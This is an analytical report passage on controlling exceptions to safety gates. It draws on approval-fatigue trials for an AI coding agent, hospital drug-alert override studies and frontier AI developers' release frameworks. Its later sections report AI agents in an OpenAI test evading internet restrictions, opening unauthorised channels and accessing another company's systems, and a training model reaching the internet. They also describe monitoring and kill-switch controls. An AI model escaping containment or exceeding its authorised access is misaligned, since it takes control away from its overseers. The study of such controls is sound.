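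Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack that drains $1 million a minute. The expected loss is $1.5 million with a signer set that takes 30 minutes to stop it, and $3.75 million with a council that takes 75 minutes. If both cause the same disruption, the signer set is the better choice only when its concentrated power costs users less than $2.25 million more than the council's would. Nobody can measure that cost with much confidence. Elem and Talmon adjust it by how favourably people wrote about interventions online, and say that this supports their prediction that public approval lowers the cost. The posts cannot confirm that prediction, because the formula already assumes it. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that such quantities are better treated as aids to thinking than as measurements.

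Losses were also concentrated, with fewer than 50 incidents accounting for about 80 per cent of the money lost. An emergency power can therefore seem useless for years and then matter a great deal. Elem and Talmon fit a power law to these losses and report a test of the fit with *p* < 0.001. A result that low normally counts against the fit, so the concentration is better supported than the power law.

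The study supports the director's request only weakly, because most of the interventions it covers stopped something. If signers halt a network by mistake, users have to wait, but the signers can restart it. A few interventions made changes that the ordinary rules would not have allowed. After a theft in November 2025, seven keyholders of the StakeWise protocol destroyed tokens in the thief's wallet and reissued them, recovering $20.7 million, and the team then started a vote to give up that power. But even those keyholders were reversing a known theft, while the director wants to begin something whose danger nobody has measured.

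Keyholders and the director also have different incentives. In their presentation of the study, Elem and Talmon argue that doing nothing can be the safe choice for a keyholder's career, because acting leaves a signature and responsibility for inaction is easier to deny. A small group that can act quickly may be needed to overcome that reluctance. The director already has commercial reasons to act and needs no extra encouragement.

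### Routine approval

People who approve many requests may stop examining them. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these prompts with an automatic classifier that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial comparing the prompts with the classifier.

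A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused.

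Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". But testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which could explain part of the drop.

Anthropic also says that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary use of the product, outside the trial. It had earlier put the figure at roughly 93 per cent. A high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and users are right to approve them.

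Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the prompts, so a poor result for human reviewers helped its case. It also advertises that customers produce more code with the classifier. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), from Unless, a company that sells AI agents, nonetheless gives the figures extra weight, arguing that Anthropic had no commercial reason to make its product look bad. Despite Anthropic's interest, the trial's large gap is hard to dismiss, but the testers were not protecting their own files and may have been less careful than they would be at work. The 89 per cent also does not account for how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

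In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players did much better than the testers, missing about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. The game was not a controlled trial, and some of its requests left out information that players needed to judge them. More attention would not have helped with those requests, just as it would not help a signer who sees only the word "approved" on a test report.

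The figures allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a routine approval provides. If people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, they are only about 1.12 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. In the earlier model of when overriding is worthwhile, the authority needed a ratio of at least 2.2. Seven such people, all approving independently, would together reach that ratio. However, the estimate combines figures from two different groups, and seven tired people would probably not err independently.

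A director who considers one release a month is better placed to review it carefully than a programmer facing the fiftieth request of the day. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so people seem to look harder at larger decisions. Even with the classifier in place, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An organisation has to keep exceptions rare if it wants its signers to keep reviewing them carefully.

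## What hospital trials and access records show

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through software that shows an alert when it finds a problem, such as an excessive dose or two drugs that react badly together. Doctors can dismiss some alerts with a click, others prompt them for a reason, and a few block the order. Researchers have studied all of these arrangements, sometimes in randomised trials, and have measured how people use overrides and what happens when a hospital restricts them.

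### Blocking the order

The review *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) describes hard stops as increasingly common but sometimes problematic. It uses the term for an alert that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. An alert that nobody can override is a hard invariant, while one that a pharmacist can lift is closer to an accountable exception. Evidence about "hard stops" may therefore concern either kind, and the best-known trial tested an alert that clinicians could get past.

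The trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Most drug alerts concern smaller risks, but Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine, the university's medical organisation, that this was one of the very few interactions shown to matter.

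*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them junior doctors, to two groups. In one group, the computer blocked any order that would combine the drugs and told the clinician that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The clinician could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as the hospital's policy already required.

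| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who ordered the combination | 55 | 45 |
| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts shown, or that the computer would have shown | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

The share of alerts followed by a new order for the drug fell by about half, from 86.5 to 42.8 per cent. Strom and Schinnar say that clinicians with the alert were 88 per cent less likely to reorder, after adjustment for differences between clinicians. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12, and odds ratios exaggerate a change when the outcome is common. Even so, few changes to hospital software have such a large effect. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

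The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six of the planned seven months because four patients in the group with the alert had received drugs late or not at all. One received the antibiotic three days late, a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment, and two others received warfarin one day and three days late. The board considered the delays serious even though the patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. It had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert that seemed certain to work.

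If the clinicians who saw the alert had behaved like the control group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended without a new order, instead of 111. The alert therefore prevented about 85 reorders, and the researchers found one delayed or missed treatment for every 21 reorders prevented. This ratio is only a rough estimate of the harm from blocking, since many patients set off several alerts. The researchers did not count how many cases of bleeding the alert prevented, so nobody can say whether it did more good than harm.

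The trial's main measure also had a weakness. It counted the alert as successful whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed the drug. The researchers found the delays only because they looked for them separately each month. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted the releases its gate had blocked without asking which ones should have gone ahead.

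According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs after the trial, some for good reason, such as having HIV. A rule with no exceptions would have been wrong for the patients who needed both. Such a rule would be easier to defend for isotretinoin during pregnancy, because the acne drug can cause severe birth defects.

Blocking also works well when the check is a simple matter of fact and the blocked action has little value. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a study in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to order a duplicate of any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3 per cent of the alerts, and the hospital avoided costs of $183,586 over two years, though this figure leaves out the time doctors spent on the phone. A computer can tell whether someone has already ordered a test,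 and refusing a duplicate rarely hurts anyone because the result already exists or is on its way.

A later review suggests that alerts in general change what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) examined 69 studies, most of them of alerts that interrupt the doctor, and 58 reported better prescribing. The proportion was lower among the randomised trials (8 of 13) than among the other studies (50 of 56), which suggests that weaker methods make alerts look more effective than they are. Only 11 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. The 58 studies that reported better prescribing include Strom's trial, although an ethics board had to stop it.

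### Asking for a reason

A gate can also leave the decision to the doctor but make it harder to proceed without thinking. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a mild version of this in another trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. In the trial, which concerned warfarin and a group of common painkillers that includes ibuprofen, some clinicians saw an alert they had to answer, while the control group saw a commercial alert they could ignore. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the alert requiring a response was not effective.

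In a trial published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, starts from the idea that many doctors already know the guidelines and prescribe the drugs anyway, so teaching the guidelines again may achieve little. The researchers randomised whole medical practices to receive none, some or all of three measures, giving eight possible combinations. One measure suggested other treatments, and another compared clinicians with their peers. The third asked clinicians for more than a response, requiring an "accountable justification".

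*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how the justification worked in a smaller pilot trial. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, the computer showed the guidelines and asked for a reason in the clinician's own words. The reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. A clinician who left the box empty could still prescribe the drug, but the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the order, nothing appeared in the record.

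Clinicians in the main trial took a course on the guidelines before the trial began. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that requiring a justification then reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points more than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

The pilot trial shows why the control group matters. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for the same kinds of infection fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent in a year, but the researchers found no significant effect from any of the three measures. Clinicians may have prescribed less because of the course they had all taken, or because they knew someone was watching. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the alerts with a drop of almost 20 points. A developer that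 starts requiring written reasons for overrides and then sees fewer requests could easily make the same error, because it has no second company to compare itself with.

The larger trial's main result covers infections for which an antibiotic was the wrong treatment. It shows that clinicians made fewer bad decisions, but not how many good prescriptions they gave up, although the software did exclude patients whose other illnesses might justify an antibiotic. In the earlier model of when overriding is worthwhile, the requirement lowered *b*, the share of unsafe actions that the authority releases, but the main result gives no figure for *a*, the share of safe actions it releases.

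The default sentence in the record is close to the third position, since the computer allowed the prescription without recording it as justified. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that an honest record can restrain people. But the control group could prescribe without giving any reason, so the trial compared a visible override with an easy one. Without a comparison to a gate that nobody could override, it cannot show whether a director who would never falsify a finding might readily sign an official exception.

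### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

When doctors can dismiss alerts freely, they dismiss most of them. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) covered more than 16,000 drug interaction alerts in a newly installed system, and doctors had overridden nearly 96 per cent of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which override rates ranged from 46 to 96 per cent and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent, according to the review for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

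The range for appropriateness is so wide partly because the alerts vary in quality. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 orders in less than a year. The researchers examined 382 of them and judged only 28, or 7.3 per cent, clinically relevant, so a doctor who ignored all 382 would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. They had chosen 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so alerts across the whole system may have been relevant more often.

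Doctors did much worse with warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, they overrode 3,221 of 4,120 such alerts (78.2 per cent). The researchers checked the medical records for 289 of the overrides and judged only 85 (29.4 per cent) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly below the limit for the drug.

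These figures show how well, at best, the doctors could tell safe orders from unsafe ones. Of every 100 kidney alerts, they overrode about 78. If the reviewed overrides are typical, 23 of those were appropriate and 55 were not. The researchers did not report on the 22 alerts that the doctors obeyed. Even if the doctors were right to obey all 22, they let through all 23 safe orders and 55 of the 77 unsafe ones, so they were only about 1.4 times as likely to let through a safe order as an unsafe one. Overriding would have done more good than harm only if the average benefit of a safe order was at least 2.4 times the average harm of an unsafe one.

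Doctors also differed in how often they overrode alerts. Forty of the 584 prescribers who received kidney alerts accounted for almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5 per cent of them, compared with an average of 70 per cent among the rest. The review for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes an analysis of more than five million alerts at one medical centre that also found large differences between clinicians. This is a good reason to name the person who grants each exception, since an average for the whole organisation could hide a few people who approve nearly everything. Frequent overriders may see patients whom the alerts fit badly, so they are not necessarily careless. In the kidney study, their overrides were appropriate only slightly less often than those of other doctors.

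Doctors' most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed include that the patient had tolerated the drugs, the benefits outweighed the risks, and there was no reasonable alternative. The first reason resembles the argument that the space shuttle had flown safely with damaged O-rings. It is often stronger in medicine because the same patient has taken the same drug, but it weakens if the dose or the patient's health has changed, as the temperature had before Challenger's launch.

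Hospitals can often gain more by improving an alert than by controlling who may override it. In a test on one group of patients, a system that used their medical records produced 93 per cent fewer alerts than a competing system and was better at finding real problems. In two other studies, prescribing became safer after inappropriate warnings about penicillin and related antibiotics were removed or changed, and severe allergic reactions did not increase.

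Bad alerts may survive because the people who run them and the people who receive them judge success differently. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment and help patients. A release gate could similarly satisfy an auditor for years while engineers learned to treat it as a formality.

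### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals also restrict who may read a patient's record. A strict rule might let only staff on the patient's own ward open it, but patients move between departments and may arrive unconscious at night. Many hospitals therefore rely on the break-glass rules described earlier.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. They found that the uses were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". They warned that exceptions increase the threat to patients' privacy and said that hospitals should therefore limit and audit their use.

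If nurses regularly need an emergency procedure to do their ordinary work, the ordinary rules probably do not fit that work. Frequent use of the procedure doesn't mean that the staff were snooping. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, points out that researchers had proposed many models for healthcare access control but had published little about what healthcare needs from them. If the rules don't fit, the remedy is to change them, so that real emergencies stand out again. NASA's thousands of shuttle waivers presented a similar problem, though NASA could not tell from their number alone which requirements were too strict and which parts were too weak.

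Frequent exceptions also overload the review that is supposed to control them. Suppose that staff use emergency access 1,000 times a month and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each case. Checking them all would take 167 hours, about one full-time job. If the hospital checks only a random 5 per cent, an employee who improperly opens 20 records has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once, but one who opens a single record has a 5 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against habitual misuse, but it would probably miss a single serious case. An AI developer whose director makes two or three exceptions a year should review every one.

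### How far the comparison goes

Some differences between releasing a frontier AI model and prescribing a drug weaken the hospital evidence both for and against the director. The director handles far fewer requests than a doctor does alerts, so hospital override rates may exaggerate how carelessly a director would act. But a doctor usually gains little by prescribing one drug rather than another, whereas the director may have a budget and a launch date to protect.

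Doctors also get more chances to learn from their mistakes than AI developers do. Strom's team checked for harm every month and found the four delayed or missed treatments within six months. If a model copied itself to an outside computer during a release, months might pass before anyone noticed, and the developer might never connect the copy with the three lost logs.

Because releases are rare, nobody could run a comparable trial on them. Suppose one way of controlling exceptions leads to an unsafe release 2.7 per cent of the time and another 5.3 per cent, like the better and worse directors in the earlier model. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 900 releases under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A developer making ten releases a year would take about 180 years to test both.

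The possible harm also differs in scale. A wrong prescription can kill, which is as irreversible as a model's escape, but it normally affects one patient. A hospital can therefore tolerate some mistaken overrides and still do more good than harm, while an escaped model might harm people anywhere, with no known upper limit. Antibiotics are a partial exception, because each needless prescription can add a little to bacterial resistance, which harms people the prescriber never meets. The trials of written reasons counted prescriptions but did not measure resistance.

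A drug interaction alert also differs from a missing log. Pharmacists know roughly what warfarin and the antibiotic do together, and after overriding the alert the doctor can order blood tests, watch for bleeding and stop the drugs. This monitoring can provide the evidence that the doctor lacked at the time of the override. The director has no estimate of what happened in the lost runs, and watching the released model for 14 days would not recover them.

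The evidence on the harm from blocking applies most directly to the case in which criminals are shutting down hospitals and the model could stop them. In that case, as in Strom's trial, a gate that holds back help can hurt patients who need it within days. Most releases have no such patients waiting, and delaying them mainly costs revenue.

A developer could make up for some of the missing experience by testing the director with invented release requests, much as Anthropic tested programmers with a dangerous command. But a director who sees only one real request a month will probably recognize the invented ones.

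## What AI developers' rules allow and what the developers have done

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or to train further. Each company applies the rules to its own models and can rewrite the rules, so its executives are in much the same position as the director in the example. In 2026 OpenAI's executives had to decide what to do with a model that might have reached the company's highest danger level.

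### Who decides at OpenAI

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI looks for capabilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes a known kind of attack significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development too.

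A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence. It can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient. These outcomes correspond closely to pass, unresolved and fail. The group only gives advice, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

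The chief executive can therefore release a model that the advisory group has not passed. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and decides whether to renew their one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may lose the seat. The Columbia investigators asked NASA for an independent technical authority to remove this weakness. The board's committee is further from the business, and OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* describes it as an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release.

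OpenAI must document the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. The group's advice should therefore remain on record even if the chief executive releases a model against it. The framework does not expressly forbid revising the finding afterwards, and OpenAI may redact what it tells the public.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it. The company says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

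Missing evidence about safeguards has a weaker effect. The advisory group can ask for more tests, but the chief executive does not have to wait for the results. If the director in the example ran OpenAI, the group could ask for the three missing containment runs, but the director could release the model without waiting for them.

### Exceptions for competition

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced the clause in similar terms.

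The clause requires public notice and a reason, but it has no end date and does not require anyone outside OpenAI to review the decision. It also rests on the idea that one more company adds little to a danger the world already faces. Suppose one careless release creates a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and ten other developers each add another 0.5 per cent because they judge that amount not meaningful. If the risks are independent, the total nearly doubles, to about 9.6 per cent.

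Competitors can affect the verdict even if OpenAI never uses the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. It could find the same safeguards insufficient in March and sufficient in April because a competitor released a dangerous model in between. In the earlier notation, the criterion *c* would have changed, and OpenAI would have had no exception to announce.

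Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It included a clause for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. If AI could help prevent the catastrophe, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments. Such an emergency would be hard to confuse with ordinary competition.

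By 2025 Anthropic had a broader exception. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions under Anthropic's 2025 policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from that year, lists escalation of high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a dangerous threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. It did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, applying stricter protections while saying it had not determined whether the model required them.

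In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That could happen, but the new condition releases Anthropic from pausing when competition is closest and its executives are under the most pressure to continue. An earlier survey, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had listed conditions for halting development among the features shared by three leading developers' policies.

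A company can still pause without having promised to. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an "alert threshold", which the company sets so as to get a warning before the model becomes dangerous, a corporate body reviews and approves a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the policy as referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils, joined by "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell in advance which council will be responsible for a decision. The 2025 framework sets out no separate appeal from the councils. Google DeepMind also says that its adoption of the measures may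 depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, set up unauthorised communication channels and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (CIOL, *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*). A containment test like the one in the example is designed to detect this kind of failure. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

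OpenAI was also preparing a new model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that, after an internal evaluation, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI compared its response with that of June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

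The Critical level created a difficulty that the High level had not, because since April 2025 the framework had committed OpenAI to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, and had put its largest planned run on hold. It also said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for this kind of training on its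 most capable models. The monitoring checks every small unit of text the model processes, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes.

By 1 September OpenAI had run more evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every stage. This description is close to the 2025 definition, so OpenAI does not seem to have moved the threshold to get a convenient answer.

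OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company kept those tools for a limited group. The release came less than a month after OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement, and its finding about the model had become more alarming in that time.

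The framework permits this, because OpenAI may still release a model after a Critical finding if it decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version from December 2023, was stricter. It allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's risk score was medium or lower with the safeguards in place. OpenAI later said that repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed approach. That criticism has some merit, because a monitor that catches hackers can make a release safer without lowering the model's score. But outsiders can no longer compare the score with a limit and have to trust OpenAI's judgment instead.

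Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether it specified a Critical standard before continuing. A statement that protections are stronger doesn't give others a published standard to check them against.

In September a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a fault in how OpenAI's network looked up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained of being at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

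OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

| Step in 2026 | The finding | The safeguards | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
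| Early August: Critical level possible | Unresolved | Stricter monitoring of Astra when it uses tools | Unchanged |
| 18 August: first pause | Still unresolved | New monitoring becomes mandatory in training | OpenAI announces a rewrite |
| 1 September: designation | Critical, on new evidence | OpenAI requires stronger protection | Threshold apparently unchanged |
| 3 September: release | Still Critical | Limits on the strongest cyber tools | Release depends on OpenAI's judgment of the safeguards |
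| September: second pause | A training run reached the internet | Further work on security | OpenAI proposes safety documents before training continues |
| Autumn: GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Safety standards not met | OpenAI takes more time | Standards keep the model back |

OpenAI did not announce at any of these steps that an unresolved finding had become a pass. It stopped work twice and withheld a valuable product, which counts against the assumption that executives always favour release. The pauses are weaker evidence about its rules, because they followed a public breach and came amid heavy political pressure. The leaders who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra also had the authority to release it.

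Astra's safeguards act as a smaller gate. They can flag harmless work by mistake, and Axios reports that they may then slow or stop a task. A task run through the programming interface stops. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the flagged action. The reviewer is then someone who wants the task finished, much like the programmers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial.

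Companies can also extend a permission by building new products on a model they have already released. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation covering "dots", always-on agents that use the model. Under the framework, a significant change in how people use a model can require a new assessment, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. An always-on agent could present different risks from a chatbot, so deciding that an old assessment still applies can matter as much as granting an exception.

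### The rewritten framework and the disputed team

The day before OpenAI announced the rewrite, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, separate leaders now handle separate risks, so the dispute is largely about whether they still form a team.

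The arrangement matters because the 2023 framework made this team responsible for the technical work and for regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Specialists spread across the company may know their own subjects better, but somebody has to assess the combined danger when a model's behavior spans two areas, such as escaping by hacking and then helping with AI research.

OpenAI also has two frameworks, but it designates only the Frontier Governance Framework as the one it must follow under California's law. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The document does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at the Critical level, or its exception for competition. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier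 Governance Framework refers to it for details of deployment decisions, so the state could argue that the older promises also bind the company. If that argument failed, OpenAI could break its promise to halt without violating this part of California's law.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The company presents material changes to the board's committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore rely on a new rule before readers learn of it; Astra went from the August warning to release in less than 30 days.

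### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

A safety gate at release comes too late if a model can escape during training. OpenAI wrote on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used such arguments in industries where failures can kill people.

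OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. But by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to link to an "approved safety case", according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Either the standard had risen quickly or the approved documents were not full safety cases.

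The word "acceptably" in the definition also combines a finding with a decision. Engineers can estimate how often a model escapes under test, but somebody else has to decide how much risk strangers should bear. At OpenAI the chief executive accepts that risk, and the Frontier Governance Framework requires a written justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. These conditions help show when to revisit the decision. For example, if the justification assumes that the model has no internet access, the decision needs another look if the model later gains it. But the requirement helps only if the person who accepts the risk understands the argument well enough to notice which assumption has failed, and neither framework sets a test for that.

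On 18 November OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to others. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on closed environments and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. It has also concluded that frontier training should take place without live internet access. As the model gains more access, its behaviour and the controls around it become more important.

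OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and that the board's committee may oversee them, which leaves open whether the group must review every stage. Neither of the two frameworks, which both predate the stage reviews, names anyone who can let a training run continue without an approved safety case. The closest published rule gives the chief executive the final decision on deployment, but it is unclear whether that rule extends to training.

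### Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that enforces some of these decisions. OpenAI introduced it on 9 November 2026. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives the job an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number is still authorised. If a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the software rejects the request.

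The job's program may keep running, as CIOL points out, but it gets nothing more from the model. OpenAI put the control where the model produces its output because research programs vary and change often. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the system refuses all requests.

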